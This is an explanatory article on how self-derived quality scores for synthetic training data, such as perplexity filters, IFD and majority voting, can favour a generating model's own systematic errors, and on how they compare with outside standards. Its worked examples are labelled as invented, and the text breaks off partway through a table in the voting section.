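# Checking quality scores for model-generated training data against outside standards

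## What is a quality score for synthetic data, and what does it claim to measure?

Synthetic data is training material that a model has written wholly or partly, such as exam questions with worked solutions, dialogues, program code, or labels for existing text. Developers of language models use a lot of it because good examples are slow and expensive for people to write, and because some material, such as medical records, is hard to get. The examples vary in quality, so developers often compute a number called a quality score for each example, or for the whole set, and train only on data that scores well.

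Many of these scores come from the model that wrote the examples, or from a closely related model. Such a model can make a mistake in an example and then give that example a high score. Whether that matters depends on what the score is supposed to measure, and people use the word "quality" for several different things.

### From generator to student

*Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), describes synthetic data production as a loop. A generator, the model that writes the data, produces a large pool of candidates from a little seed material. A scorer, which may be a second model, a fixed procedure or the generator itself, then rates them. Developers discard the low-scoring candidates and train a student model on the rest. The student can become the generator for the next round, so a mistake that the scorer misses may reappear in the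 next pool. In practice, filtering has several stages: removing near-duplicates, removing text to which a reference model assigns low probability, checking formats, and collecting ratings from a judge model.

Suppose a generator is given the question "A clinic opens on 3 March and closes for good at the end of 10 March. On how many days is it open?" and answers "10 − 3 = 7, so seven days." The right answer is eight, since both end days count. If the generator subtracts this way in every question of this type, it is making a systematic error, a mistake that recurs across related examples because the model has learned something false or has a fixed habit. A slip that turned up once in a thousand answers would be a random error.

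A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives every possible next token a probability. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually follows. Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, write the loss on a whole solution as a sum over its tokens:

loss = Σₜ −log p(yₜ | y₍<t₎, x)

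Here x is the question, yₜ is the token at position t, and y₍<t₎ is the part of the answer before it. Quality scores usually take the average per token instead, so that a text does not score badly just for being long. Perplexity is the exponential of that average.

Suppose that at the decisive point in the clinic answer, the generator gives "7", which is wrong, a probability of 0.90 and "8", which is right, a probability of 0.05. These figures are invented. With natural logarithms, the loss at that point is about 0.11 for "7" and 3.0 for "8", or a perplexity of 1.1 against 20. A filter that selects for low loss under this model will keep the wrong answer and throw out a correct one.

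Loss under the generator is a self-derived score, meaning one computed from the loss, agreement or judgement of the generator or a closely related model. An external standard is a measure of quality whose errors do not come from the generator or the scorer. A calendar is a sufficient standard for the clinic question, while other data may need a proof checker, an expert's label or a real outcome.

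### Correctness, training utility and coverage

The most familiar meaning of quality is correctness, which means that the item is true or its solution is right. Whether an item counts as correct depends on which part someone checks. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026) used a program to check the individual steps of models' written reasoning on grade-school mathematics. On the hardest problems, 31.6% of the correct answers came with invalid reasoning, and a filter that compares only final answers would have passed them all. More than half of those invalid solutions passed every check of syntax and arithmetic and failed only when the program tested whether the steps followed from the problem's structure.

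Training utility is a different property: the change in a student's measured performance after training on the data. It can be high even for items that are plainly wrong. Yu and colleagues drew 3,000 mathematics problems and had Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, write 16 solutions to each. They used an automatic checker to sort the 48,000 solutions into 22,222 with a correct final answer and 25,778 with a wrong one, then trained separate students on each set. On mathematics benchmarks, the students trained on solutions with wrong answers reached 97.7% of the accuracy of those trained on solutions with correct answers, and gained 94.7% as much over the starting model.

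Yu and colleagues tested one student, Qwen3-4B-Base, on the same problems whose wrong solutions it had trained on. Its accuracy rose from about 13% to 34.6%, so it had not simply memorised the errors. The same model trained on correct solutions reached 36.4%. Their explanation is that long worked solutions mostly teach a way of working, such as splitting a problem into parts and carrying a derivation through, and that a local error can make the answer wrong while leaving the approach intact. *Shape of Thought* (2025) similarly reports that model-written solutions with wrong final answers could train a student better than correct solutions written by people, apparently because the model-written text was closer to what the student itself tends to produce.

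Correctness still matters despite these results. Yu and colleagues selected solutions only for having a wrong final answer, and nothing in the selection made their errors alike. A training set of several thousand day counts that are all one too low would be different, because a model could learn the same error from every example.

Training utility also depends on which student model is trained on the data. In *Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained one small student, Qwen2.5-0.5B, on text that several models had generated without a prompt. The student's own text helped it most. Text from Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model of the same line, came second, ahead of text from the stronger but differently trained Qwen3-8B. Text from a Llama model often did harm. The student's average loss was almost the same on its own text (9.10) as on the Llama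 text (9.01), although its own text improved its reasoning and the Llama text left it flat or worse. A score that does not account for the student is therefore at best a rough guide to training utility.

The third meaning is coverage, the share of the cases that matter that the data contains. Only a set of examples can have coverage, not a single example. People often measure diversity instead, which is how much the examples differ from one another. But ten thousand day-count questions with varied names, places and wording may be diverse by most measures and still include no leap year. *When Does Training on Synthetic Data Provably Work?*, a theoretical paper from 2026, states that if synthetic data covers only part of the real range of cases, the best possible predictor and one designed to fail on the uncovered part will have the same measured error on that data.

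Filtering for correctness can reduce a dataset's coverage of difficult problems. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), keeping only the reasoning traces with correct answers shrank a set of 1,000 to 421. The standard deviation of trace length fell from about 36,300 tokens to 8,300, because the filter mostly removed long attempts at difficult problems. *Hint Tuning* argues that student models learn from those attempts to spend more effort on harder questions. But the unfiltered set was more than twice as large, so part of any advantage may come from its size.

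Covering more problems does not always produce a better student model. Yu and colleagues held the number of sampled solutions roughly constant and compared training on 500 problems with 128 attempts each against 16,000 problems with four attempts each. The two students did about equally well on five mathematics benchmarks. A few hundred problems may be enough to teach a model a way of working, but they would hardly be enough to teach it facts.

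Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Training-Aware Target Coverage for Synthetic Data Selection*, put these quantities into one equation. They take a linear model that trains on real data plus a selected synthetic set S, and define the value of S as the resulting fall in expected error on the target task. They show that

V(S) = G_info(S) − C_noise(S) − C_bias(S)

The first term is the information that the synthetic inputs add, beyond what the real data supply, in directions that matter for the task. The second is the penalty for extra random error in the synthetic labels, and the third is the penalty for systematic error. A flawless item in a region that the data already cover well adds almost nothing, because its first term is near zero. A question about an unfamiliar kind of date can have a large first term and an even larger third one. An item's value also changes as the set grows, because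 what it adds depends on what the set already contains.

Ba and colleagues also prove a result relevant to self-derived scores. If the real data contain nothing about some direction that matters for the task, no one can tell the truth from a systematic error using the synthetic labels, because a different truth with a different error would have produced the same labels. Telling them apart requires real labelled data from that direction. The proof covers linear models, and language models are not linear, but it is hard to see how a more complicated model would avoid the problem.

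### Inspecting the data and training on it

A synthetic dataset can be evaluated extrinsically or intrinsically. Extrinsic evaluation means training a student model on the data and testing it on real held-out tasks. This measures training utility directly, but it requires a full training run for every version of the data and gives one result for the whole set, so it is of little use for choosing individual items. Intrinsic evaluation means inspecting the data themselves for correctness, diversity, format or overlap with known tests. It takes little compute and works item by item. Van Duijn and colleagues call intrinsic metrics "only proxies for usefulness", since a dataset can pass checks of correctness and diversity and still fail to help a student, or even harm it. Self-derived scores and a proof checker's verdicts are both intrinsic, but their errors come from different sources.

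*A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) catalogues intrinsic metrics for six types of data, including plain text, tables, video and the records of software agents. Its overview lists about twenty metrics for text and a dozen more for reasoning data. Examples include the share of sentences that a grammar classifier accepts, the ratio of distinct words to total words, and the rate at which sampled answers to the same question agree.

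Available metrics for the quality of generated data are underused. Zhang and colleagues observe that most evaluations of such data are extrinsic and that intrinsic evaluation "remains comparatively underdeveloped". They audited eight representative works on text and found that none fully reported a dedicated metric for whether the text was well formed, though two did so in part. This is limited evidence, because the eight works were a sample of method types rather than a full survey, and only two are classed as generation methods. The rest build corpora or develop evaluations.

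Of the seven works on reasoning data in the audit, five explicitly checked answers, but only one explicitly evaluated whether the intermediate steps supported the conclusion. Only two explicitly examined how well a stand-in signal, such as a judge model's rating, matched the standard it replaced.

Practitioners described a similar situation in interviews for *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline* (Kapania, Ballard and colleagues, 2025). The study interviewed 19 people who build generative AI and ten responsible AI specialists at 14 US organisations between May and August 2024. Participants described validation as a consistent bottleneck. Most of it was manual "spot-checking" or "eyeballing". One participant looked at examples every few weeks, and another scrolled through each new dataset to see whether it made sense. A few ran small studies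 with experts such as doctors, or trained on small samples to see the effect. Several said their companies prioritised scaling up generation.

One participant's team used the generating model's own confidence to validate its output. It treated items above 90% as high quality and those around 30% as low, and the participant acknowledged that the logic was circular. Another participant defined diversity mainly by how few redundant examples came out of a thousand calls to the generator. These interviews, now more than two years old, show that working teams have relied on self-derived scores, but not how common such rules are.

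### Consistency and validity

A 90% confidence rule may well be consistent. If we run it twice on the clinic question, it will probably accept "seven days" both times. Measurement theorists call this consistency reliability, meaning that repeated measurement gives the same result. Validity means that the instrument measures what it is supposed to measure. *To be FAIR or RIGHT?* (2026) illustrates the difference with a survey that forces respondents to answer in a certain way. The results will be highly repeatable but will reveal nothing about what the respondents think. Repeating a measurement exposes random error, because random error makes scores inconsistent, but it can miss systematic error, which can leave scores consistent.

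Measurement theory traditionally divides validity into three types, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) sets them out as questions to put to an AI evaluation:

- Content validity: does the score cover the full scope of the thing in question, or only an easily measured part? Confidence in an answer leaves out coverage altogether.
- Criterion validity: does the score agree with an independent measure of the same thing? For the clinic item, this means comparing confidence with the calendar over many such questions.
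- Construct validity: does the score behave as a measure of the underlying concept should? It ought to move with related measures and stay unmoved by unrelated ones, such as a change of wording that leaves the answer the same.

*Medical Large Language Model Benchmarks Should Prioritize Construct Validity* (2025) defines a criterion as an external, observable outcome, which can be measured at the same time as the score (concurrent) or later (predictive). For synthetic data, an expert's label is a concurrent criterion for correctness, and a student model's results after training are a predictive criterion for training utility. A score can do well against one of these and badly against the other, so a claim that a score is valid is incomplete unless it specifies the criterion.

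Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) run both kinds of test in *AutoMetrics*, a system that builds automatic metrics from small amounts of human feedback. For criterion validity, they compare a metric's ranking with that of human raters using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical order, 0 for no relation and −1 for reversed order. On a text-simplification task, a judge model based on Qwen3-32B reached 0.29. Ignoring ties, that means it put about 65 of every 100 pairs in the same order as the human raters, where guessing would give 50. For construct validity, they check whether a text's score falls when they deliberately damage the text and stays steady when they reword it harmlessly.

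The clinic item could pass this second kind of test and still be wrong. Garbling the answer will probably lower the generator's confidence, while rephrasing it may have little effect. Using a sister model's rating as the criterion wouldn't help if that model also subtracts the dates, because the two scores would agree on "seven" and the agreement would look like criterion validity.

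## Why does a score built on a model's own loss favour what the model already believes?

Loss takes the least compute of any self-derived score, because a developer only has to pass a text through the model once. Some filters keep text with low loss, some prefer text with high loss, and others drop both extremes. All of them rely on a measure of how well the model predicts the text. If the same model wrote the text, the loss can be low no matter how many errors the text contains.

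### Keeping text with low perplexity

The simplest rule computes the perplexity of each answer and discards everything above a limit:

PPL(y | x) = exp( −(1/N) Σₜ log q(yₜ | x, y₍<t₎) ); keep y if PPL(y | x) ≤ τ

Here q is the model that computes the loss, N is the number of tokens in the answer y, and τ is the limit. With natural logarithms, loss is measured in nats, and a limit of 1 nat on average loss is the same as a limit of about 2.72 on perplexity.

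Ji, Tian and colleagues (2025) used this rule in *AM-Thinking-v1* to prepare training data for a reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. They computed the perplexity of each model-written response with another 32-billion-parameter model they had trained earlier, and threw out responses above a threshold. The filter therefore favoured responses like those their earlier model would have produced.

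They also needed a separate filter for responses that keep repeating the same phrase. Repetition lowers perplexity because a phrase that has just occurred several times is easy to predict. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) demonstrates this on a handful of text continuations, using the open model OLMo2-13B only as the scorer. The continuations with the lowest perplexity were one made up of repetitions and one with very simple words and structure. The one with the highest was well formed but used the word "carrot" in an unusual place. Low perplexity identifies predictable text, which judge models also tend to prefer.

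### Why the truth drops out

Predictability is useful evidence in one setting. Suppose real answers to a question x follow a distribution p, and a model q assigns probabilities to them. The model's expected loss on real answers is

E_{y∼p}[−log q(y | x)] = −Σ p log q = −Σ p log p + Σ p log(p/q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the real answers, or how unpredictable they are. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model is from the real distribution, and is zero only when the two are identical. H(p) does not depend on the model, so if one model has a lower expected loss than another on the same real text, it must be closer to the real distribution. This is why researchers use loss on human-written text to compare models.

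Now let the model write the answers itself. The average runs over q instead of p:

E_{y∼q}[−log q(y | x)] = −Σ q log q = H(q)

The formula no longer contains the real distribution p. It contains only the model's own entropy, which is low whenever the model is confident, even if it is wrong.

In the clinic question, the right answer is eight days and the tempting wrong one is seven. Suppose one model gives "8" a probability of 0.95 and "7" a probability of 0.05, and another model reverses these probabilities. Both have an expected loss of about 0.20 nats on answers they write themselves. On the correct answer, the first model has a loss of 0.05 and the second a loss of 3.0. Sampling more self-written text wouldn't reveal this difference, because it only gives a better estimate of H(q), which is the same for both models.

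A model's loss can still help identify true answers. Models learn from a great deal of accurate human text, so on many questions the answer with the lowest loss is also the true one. But wherever a model has learned something false, its loss favours the false answer.

Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) show in *Temperature, Not Knowledge* that a model's entropy can fall without its accuracy improving. They had Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, answer 3,000 trivia questions, trained it on its own answers, and repeated this for five rounds. The entropy of the model's predictions on its own answers fell by 60% between the start and round four, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats per token. Accuracy on a separate set of 600 multiple-choice questions barely changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7% after all five rounds. Anyone tracking only the perplexity of the generated answers would have thought the data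 were improving. Among the 20% of multiple-choice answers in which the model was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

Training on self-written text need not have this effect. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected gradient (the average direction in which training pushes its parameters θ) is zero:

E_{y∼q}[∇_θ log q(y)] = Σ q(y) ∇_θ log q(y) = ∇_θ Σ q(y) = ∇_θ 1 = 0

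Sumit and colleagues attribute the growing confidence to two departures from this ideal. They trained on each answer twice, and their sampling method cut off unlikely tokens. When they changed both, entropy stayed flat, at 0.292 nats in the first round and 0.296 in the last measured round, though they ran this version only once.

A low-loss filter is another such departure, since it removes the answers that the model considers unlikely. In a further single run, Sumit and colleagues kept only the more confident half of each round's answers. The model started out calibrated, meaning that its average confidence matched its accuracy, but ended with confidence 4.6 percentage points above accuracy. With a random half of the answers and the same number of training steps, confidence ended 0.3 points below accuracy. They present the confidence result as a warning, which is about as much as one run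 can support.

### A cut-off that raises average accuracy

A low-loss filter can raise a dataset's average accuracy while removing every correct answer to the questions where the model has a false belief. As an invented example, suppose 80% of a model's questions are familiar, and it answers these correctly with probability 0.9. The other 20% are misleading, and on these it gives one particular wrong answer with probability 0.65 and the right answer with probability 0.25. In both cases, the remaining 0.1 is spread over other wrong answers. Each answer counts as a single unit, so its loss is −log of its probability.

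| Question | Answer | Probability | Loss (nats) | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | right | 0.90 | 0.11 | 72% |
| Familiar | other wrong answers | 0.10 in total | at least 2.30 | 8% |
| Misleading | favoured wrong answer | 0.65 | 0.43 | 13% |
| Misleading | right | 0.25 | 1.39 | 5% |
| Misleading | other wrong answers | 0.10 in total | at least 2.30 | 2% |

Before filtering, accuracy is 72% + 5% = 77%. A cut-off of 1.0 nat keeps the right answers to familiar questions and the favoured wrong answer to misleading ones, which together make up 85% of the pool. Accuracy rises to 72/85, or about 85%, so by the usual measure the filter has worked.

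On misleading questions, however, the filter has cut accuracy from 25% to zero, so a student is now trained only on the favoured wrong answer to those questions. Before filtering, 23% of answers were wrong, and 10 of those 23 percentage points were scattered among many different mistakes. The filter removed all of these scattered errors, so every remaining error is the favoured one.

Changing the cut-off does not solve the problem:

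| Cut-off (nats) | Answers kept | Accuracy overall | Accuracy on misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 77% | 25% |
| 2.0 | 90% | 86% | 28% |
| 1.0 | 85% | 85% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 72% | 100% | no answers left |

The strictest cut-off removes every error, but it also removes every misleading question, so the dataset no longer covers them. The loosest removes only scattered mistakes, which improves the data slightly throughout. No cut-off can keep the right answers to misleading questions while removing the wrong answer the model favours, because the wrong answer has the lower loss. Choosing the best cut-off requires knowing which answers are right, so nobody could do it from the losses alone.

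Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, observed the same pattern in trained classifiers. They let image and text classifiers answer only when confidence passed a threshold, and compared accuracy across groups in five datasets. Raising the threshold increased average accuracy on all five. On a dataset of celebrity photographs, where classifiers had to identify hair colour, which correlated with gender, accuracy on the worst group fell because the classifier was more likely to be wrong about those pictures when it was more confident. Results for the worst group were mixed on three other datasets. On the fifth, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose for every group, but unequally. When the classifier answered only half of the cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% on the worst group and from 77% to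 95% on the next-worst.

These classifiers were abstaining on test cases, and nobody trained a student model on the remaining answers. But a low-loss filter selects answers in the same way, so the accuracy of the answers it keeps should change in the same way. Jones and colleagues also prove that, when a classifier's confidence scores have a certain symmetrical shape, accuracy before filtering largely determines whether stricter filtering helps or hurts. This suggests that developers should check low-accuracy slices of a dataset before applying a confidence cut-off to the whole dataset.

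Language models make confident errors often enough for this to matter. Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, looked for questions that a model answered correctly in repeated tests but got wrong when the prompt had a different style, such as that of a child asking for help with a school project. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the certainty threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. With one version of Mistral, about 20% of the wrong answers had a probability of at least 0.5. After instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, about 20% had a probability of at least 0.9.

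The confident errors also recurred. Simhi and colleagues compared the errors that a Llama model made with high certainty under two prompt styles. The two sets overlapped by 27%, compared with less than 4% for random sets of errors of the same size. Their study excluded questions to which the model simply holds a wrong answer, such as those where it has a fixed habit of subtracting dates. The 10% to 40% range therefore doesn't estimate how many of a model's errors are confident overall. A loss filter seems least suitable for the excluded cases.

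### When selecting for low loss helps

Low-loss selection has real successes, and the same example can explain them. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, study a procedure they call sharpening. A model writes N answers to each question, and the one with the highest log-probability under that same model becomes training data:

y* = argmax over y₁, …, y_N of log q(yᵢ | x)

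In tests on six tasks and seven models, the selection step, choosing from 50 answers per question, often gave better accuracy than greedy decoding, in which the model picks the most probable token at each step. On one set of mathematics problems, the correct solutions written by a small model, Phi3.5-Mini, were noticeably more probable than the incorrect ones. Training on the selected answers also improved performance for some models and tasks.

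Huang and colleagues stress that this procedure cannot create information that the model lacks. It works because finding a model's most probable answer can be very hard, while computing the probability of a given answer is easy. The model may therefore give a good answer a high probability and still fail to produce it reliably. In the invented example, picking the most probable answer to every question would raise accuracy from 77% to 80%, getting every familiar question right and every misleading question wrong. Sharpening helps where the most probable answer is correct, and identifying those cases requires outside evidence.

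Low loss can also be a reasonable guide to clean data when the model did not write the text. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) describes a model that starts from random parameters and repeatedly selects examples that look clean, which it can identify by their low training loss. Training on a mixture with 30% or 40% of such examples gave better results than training on all the data. The model had not written those data, so the formula with p in it applies. If most labels are right and the wrong ones are scattered, a model learns the common pattern first, and the wrong labels stand out by their high loss. The paper also warns that errors can accumulate from round to round until the selected set is biased.

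### One wrong token in a long answer

The example treated each answer as a single unit, but many synthetic answers are hundreds of tokens long. Averaging the loss over those tokens makes the score less sensitive to whether the answer is right.

In the original clinic answer, the wrong "7" had a loss of 0.11 and the right "8" a loss of 3.0. If that token were part of a 300-token solution, switching from "7" to "8" would raise the average loss by only 2.9/300, or about 0.01 nats. Different wording elsewhere in the solution could easily change the average more. The filter would no longer reject the right answer, but the arithmetic would have almost no effect on its decision.

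*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a strong version of this point for a model that must copy a string of zeros and ones. Under standard assumptions about how the model represents position, and with greedy decoding, if the model can copy some endlessly long string with complete certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly even though its average loss on the correct copy approaches zero as the strings get longer. This happens because such a model responds almost identically to two long strings that differ in very few places. If it has learned to copy a long run of zeros, it will also tend to write a zero at the end of a string whose last digit is one. The loss on that single mistake cannot exceed a fixed maximum, and the average divides it by the length of the string.

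In tests with a small purpose-built model and with Google's Gemma 3 4B, the average losses on the two strings got closer as the strings grew longer, although Gemma's results were noisy. The theorem is about comparing models, and copying digits is an artificial task, but the theorem is relevant to data filters because they use the same average. It also shows that using external text does not fully solve the problem, since the loss was close to zero even though it was measured on the correct copy.

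*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of a model trained on Wikipedia, one of them with added noise to protect the privacy of individual examples. On science topics, the private version often had the lower perplexity. The researchers then split the generated articles into separate claims and used another model to check each claim against the original Wikipedia article. On average, 53.6% of the private version's claims held up, against 56.1% for the ordinary version. The private version therefore did slightly worse on this check, despite its often lower perplexity.

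### Dropping both extremes

Some developers conclude that text with very low loss is not worth training on, because the student can already produce it. Yu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *SynthCoder*, built a system for completing program code and discarded the 5% of examples with the lowest perplexity as well as the 5% with the highest:

keep y if P₅ < PPL(y) < P₉₅

P₅ and P₉₅ are the 5th and 95th percentiles of perplexity in the dataset. They reasoned that the lowest-scoring examples contain what the model has already mastered, and that the highest-scoring ones include a larger share of errors. They computed perplexity with the base model of each family they were about to train, so each student had its own filtered dataset. The code came from public repositories with at least 256 stars, so people's reactions to it had already played a part in the selection.

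When a model wrote the data, the same rule can miss the mistakes that model favours. In the example with familiar and misleading questions, cutting 5% from each end would remove some of the correct answers to familiar questions and half of the scattered mistakes, leaving accuracy at 80%. Every copy of the favoured wrong answer would remain, because its loss of 0.43 is well inside the band. A narrower band from 1.0 to 2.0 nats would keep only correct answers, but only because of the numbers chosen for this example. *TuneShift-KD* (2026), which reviews perplexity filters, notes that earlier work found that the best level of perplexity depends on the dataset.

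### Preferring high loss

The best-known score that favours difficult examples is Instruction-Following Difficulty, or IFD. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *From Quantity to Quality*, introduced it to choose examples for instruction tuning. They compute the average loss on an answer A twice, once after the model has read the instruction Q and once without it, and divide:

IFD(Q, A) = L(A | Q) / L(A)

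where L(A | Q) = −(1/N) Σₜ log q(aₜ | Q, a₍<t₎) and L(A) = −(1/N) Σₜ log q(aₜ | a₍<t₎)

Dividing by L(A) partly corrects for answers that are hard to predict regardless of the instruction. A ratio near zero means the instruction makes the answer easy to predict. A ratio above 1 means the instruction makes the answer harder to predict, which Li and colleagues take as a sign that the instruction and answer do not match. They discard those examples and keep the highest-scoring of the rest.

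The student's own base model computes the loss, after brief training on about 1,000 examples from the dataset. In the main test, the student was LLaMA-7B, while an unrelated OpenAI model had written the 52,002 training examples. This form of IFD therefore compares the data with the student's predictions and does not use the generator's loss.

Li and colleagues found that a student trained on the top 5% of those examples could do better than one trained on all of them. Three people compared the two students' answers to 100 instructions and preferred those of the student trained on 5% in 49 cases and those of the other student in 26, with 25 ties. On a test of science questions, accuracy rose from 42.7% to 53.9%. But on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it fell from 41.7% to 36.5%, and a second dataset produced a similar drop. So training on data selected by IFD can improve how a model responds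 to requests but make it worse at a test where factual errors count.

Later researchers often write IFD as a ratio of perplexities instead of losses. *T-SHIRT* (Fu, Hamman and Dutta, 2025) uses this version, which equals exp(L(A | Q) − L(A)). Both ratios equal 1 when the instruction leaves the loss unchanged, but they can rank examples differently. Suppose one answer has a loss of 0.2 with the instruction and 0.4 without, and another has losses of 2.0 and 3.0. The ratio of losses puts the second answer higher, at 0.67 against 0.50. The ratio of perplexities puts the first higher, at 0.82 against 0.37. Two teams that say they select by IFD may therefore choose quite different data.

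Fu and colleagues also found that IFD is sensitive to wording. In one training example that asked for the average of four numbers, replacing "average" with "mean" sharply lowered the score, although the task was the same. They also point out that an answer can score 0.99, close to the top of the permitted range, even if the instruction barely affects any of its tokens. When GPT-2, an old and very small model, scored one popular dataset, the instruction barely affected about 22% of answer tokens.

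A more basic problem with high loss is that it doesn't distinguish answers that correct the model's mistakes from answers that are themselves mistakes. If the generator gives "8" and "9" each a probability of 0.05 on the clinic question, both answers have a loss of 3.0. In the example with familiar and misleading questions, keeping only answers with a loss above 1.0 would recover all the correct answers to misleading questions, but these would make up a third of the selected data. The other two thirds would be scattered mistakes.

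The limit of 1 on IFD may even remove corrections. Suppose the scorer wrongly believes that the answer to the clinic question is "7", when it is "8". It gives each of these one-token answers a probability of 0.10 before seeing the question, then 0.90 for "7" and 0.05 for "8" after seeing it. The IFD is 0.11/2.30, or about 0.05, for "7" and 3.00/2.30, or about 1.3, for "8". The rule therefore discards the correct answer as a mismatch. The low rank of the wrong answer gives the student some protection, but the student still doesn't get the correction.

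Other filters use the same signal in the opposite way. *Data filtering methods for training language models* (2026) describes methods that remove examples if a trained model assigns low confidence to their labels, on the assumption that those labels are wrong. An IFD filter might rank those examples highly. Which approach is better depends on how many of the surprising labels in a dataset are errors, which cannot be determined from the loss.

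Preferring difficult examples works best once something else has established that they are correct. *Confidence as a Reward* (2025) reports an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 30 solutions to each mathematics problem. From several correct solutions to the same problem, other models picked the ones they were most and least confident in. A student based on Llama 3 did significantly better after training on the low-confidence solutions. Because all the solutions compared were correct, choosing those with low confidence could favour unfamiliar methods without adding wrong answers.

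An example that is difficult for a model is not necessarily useful to it. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, Han and Huang (2026) measured how much each example helped a model with related tasks when it was placed in the prompt. The top 10% of examples by this measure and the top 10% by IFD overlapped by 10.1% in one dataset and 14.4% in another, where two random lists would overlap by about 10%. Across the full datasets, the rankings agreed somewhat, with correlations of 0.39 and 0.26, and selection by IFD remained a strong competitor when they trained student models on the selected examples. Their measure of help is the fall in IFD on the related tasks, so both scores are based on loss and neither tests correctness.

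### Using a label from outside

Loss becomes more informative when the text whose loss we measure comes from an outside source. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithLens*, do this with synthetic explanations. Their goal was to train a model that judges whether a claim is faithful to a document and explains its verdict. DeepSeek-V3.2-Think, a large reasoning model, wrote a chain of reasoning r, an explanation e and a verdict for each pair of document d and claim c. The original datasets already had a label y* for each pair. Si and colleagues first discarded every item where the model's verdict disagreed with that label, and then applied this rule:

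keep e if PPL(y* | d, c, r, e) < PPL(y* | d, c, r)

An explanation is kept only if reading it makes the correct label easier to predict. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the student model before training, computes the perplexity. The score therefore still uses the model's own loss, but measures it on a label that the model did not produce.

Suppose an explanation for the clinic question is "subtract the first date from the last", and reading it changes the model's probability for "7" from 0.90 to 0.97 and for "8" from 0.05 to 0.02. If the label is the generator's own answer, "7", the filter keeps the explanation because it lowers the loss. If the label is "8", taken from a calendar, the loss rises from 3.0 to 3.9 and the filter removes the explanation.

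The rule checks whether an explanation leads the student towards the label, not whether the explanation is sound, so an explanation such as "The clinic is open for eight days because eight is a lucky number" would probably pass. The rule would also carry over errors in the original labels, since it would favour explanations that support them.

### Using a different model's loss

Another option is to keep the synthetic text and change the scorer. If a generator g writes the answers and a different model q computes the loss, the expected loss is

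E_{y∼g}[−log q(y | x)] = H(g) + KL(g‖q)

The truth p is missing here too. The score now measures how predictable the generator is and how far it differs from the second model. The filter can still help if the second model doesn't share the generator's false beliefs. Suppose that, on the misleading questions in the example, the second model gives the generator's favoured wrong answer a probability of only 0.10 and the right answer 0.70, and that it treats familiar questions as before. A cut-off of 1.0 nat then removes the wrong answer, which has a loss of 2.3, and keeps the right one, which has a loss of 0.36. But if the second model gives the wrong answer a probability of 0.50, the filter keeps that answer because its loss is only 0.69.

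*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025), a theoretical study, reaches a similar conclusion for linear regression, which fits straight-line relationships to data. Retraining on synthetic data that a verifier has approved can improve a model in the short term, depending on the verifier's bias and how strictly it selects the data.

Changing the scorer can also help less than hoped. Li and colleagues cite follow-up work in which weak models such as GPT-2 gave IFD scores consistent with those of much stronger models, and developers now rely on this to save computing time. If the scores agree so well, an unrelated model's score adds little information to the student's own. *TuneShift-KD* filters synthetic data by a difference between perplexities, to pass on the specialised knowledge of a fine-tuned model. Taking a difference can cancel out how hard a text is to predict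 in general, but the result is still calculated from model probabilities.

Checking examples against an outside standard before applying the loss score avoids part of the problem. In *Quality over Quantity*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) selected from GPT-4o-generated training examples for Verilog, a language engineers use to design computer chips. They first ran each program in a simulator and discarded those that failed their tests. They then removed examples with an IFD of 1 or more and favoured the highest scores among the rest. They also selected for variety in the structure of the code. A 7-billion-parameter student model trained on 20% to 25% of the data solved 44.1% of test problems at the first attempt, compared with 37.2% after training on everything. This result reflects the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much IFD contributed.

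In this arrangement, a surprising program has at least compiled and passed a test before the filter rewards it for being surprising. The simulator's errors do not come from GPT-4o, but GPT-4o wrote the tests after reading both the instruction and the program. If it misread the instruction in the same way when writing the program and the test, the program would pass in the simulator even though it did not follow the instruction.

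## What happens when a model grades its own data by agreement or judgement?

Calculating a loss score requires the probabilities a model assigns to the words in a text, which companies that sell access to their models do not always reveal. Many developers instead ask the generator the same question several times and measure how often its answers match, or show it an answer and ask whether it is right. Either method can expose a mistake only if the model does not repeat that mistake when it answers again or judges the answer.

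### Voting among a model's own answers

To score by agreement, a developer samples N answers to one question, with enough randomness that they can differ, and takes the most frequent answer as the label. The share of votes for that answer serves as the confidence:

vote share = (number of samples that give the winning answer) / N

Picking a model's most common answer to a question is called a majority vote, although that answer may have less than half of the votes. Developers often discard questions where the winning answer's share of the votes falls below a threshold.

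Voting removes scattered errors very well. Suppose a model answers a hard question correctly 30% of the time and gives each of seven wrong answers 10% of the time. With 100 samples, the right answer gets the most votes more than 99% of the time, even though its vote share is only about 0.3. But if one wrong answer is more common than the right one, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick a wrong answer.

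The invented example of familiar and misleading questions contains both cases, since on the misleading ones the model gives the same wrong answer 65% of the time. If the other wrong answers all differ and ties break at random, voting has this effect:

| Answers sampled per question | Labels right, familiar questions | Labels right, misleading questions | Labels right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 25% | 77% |
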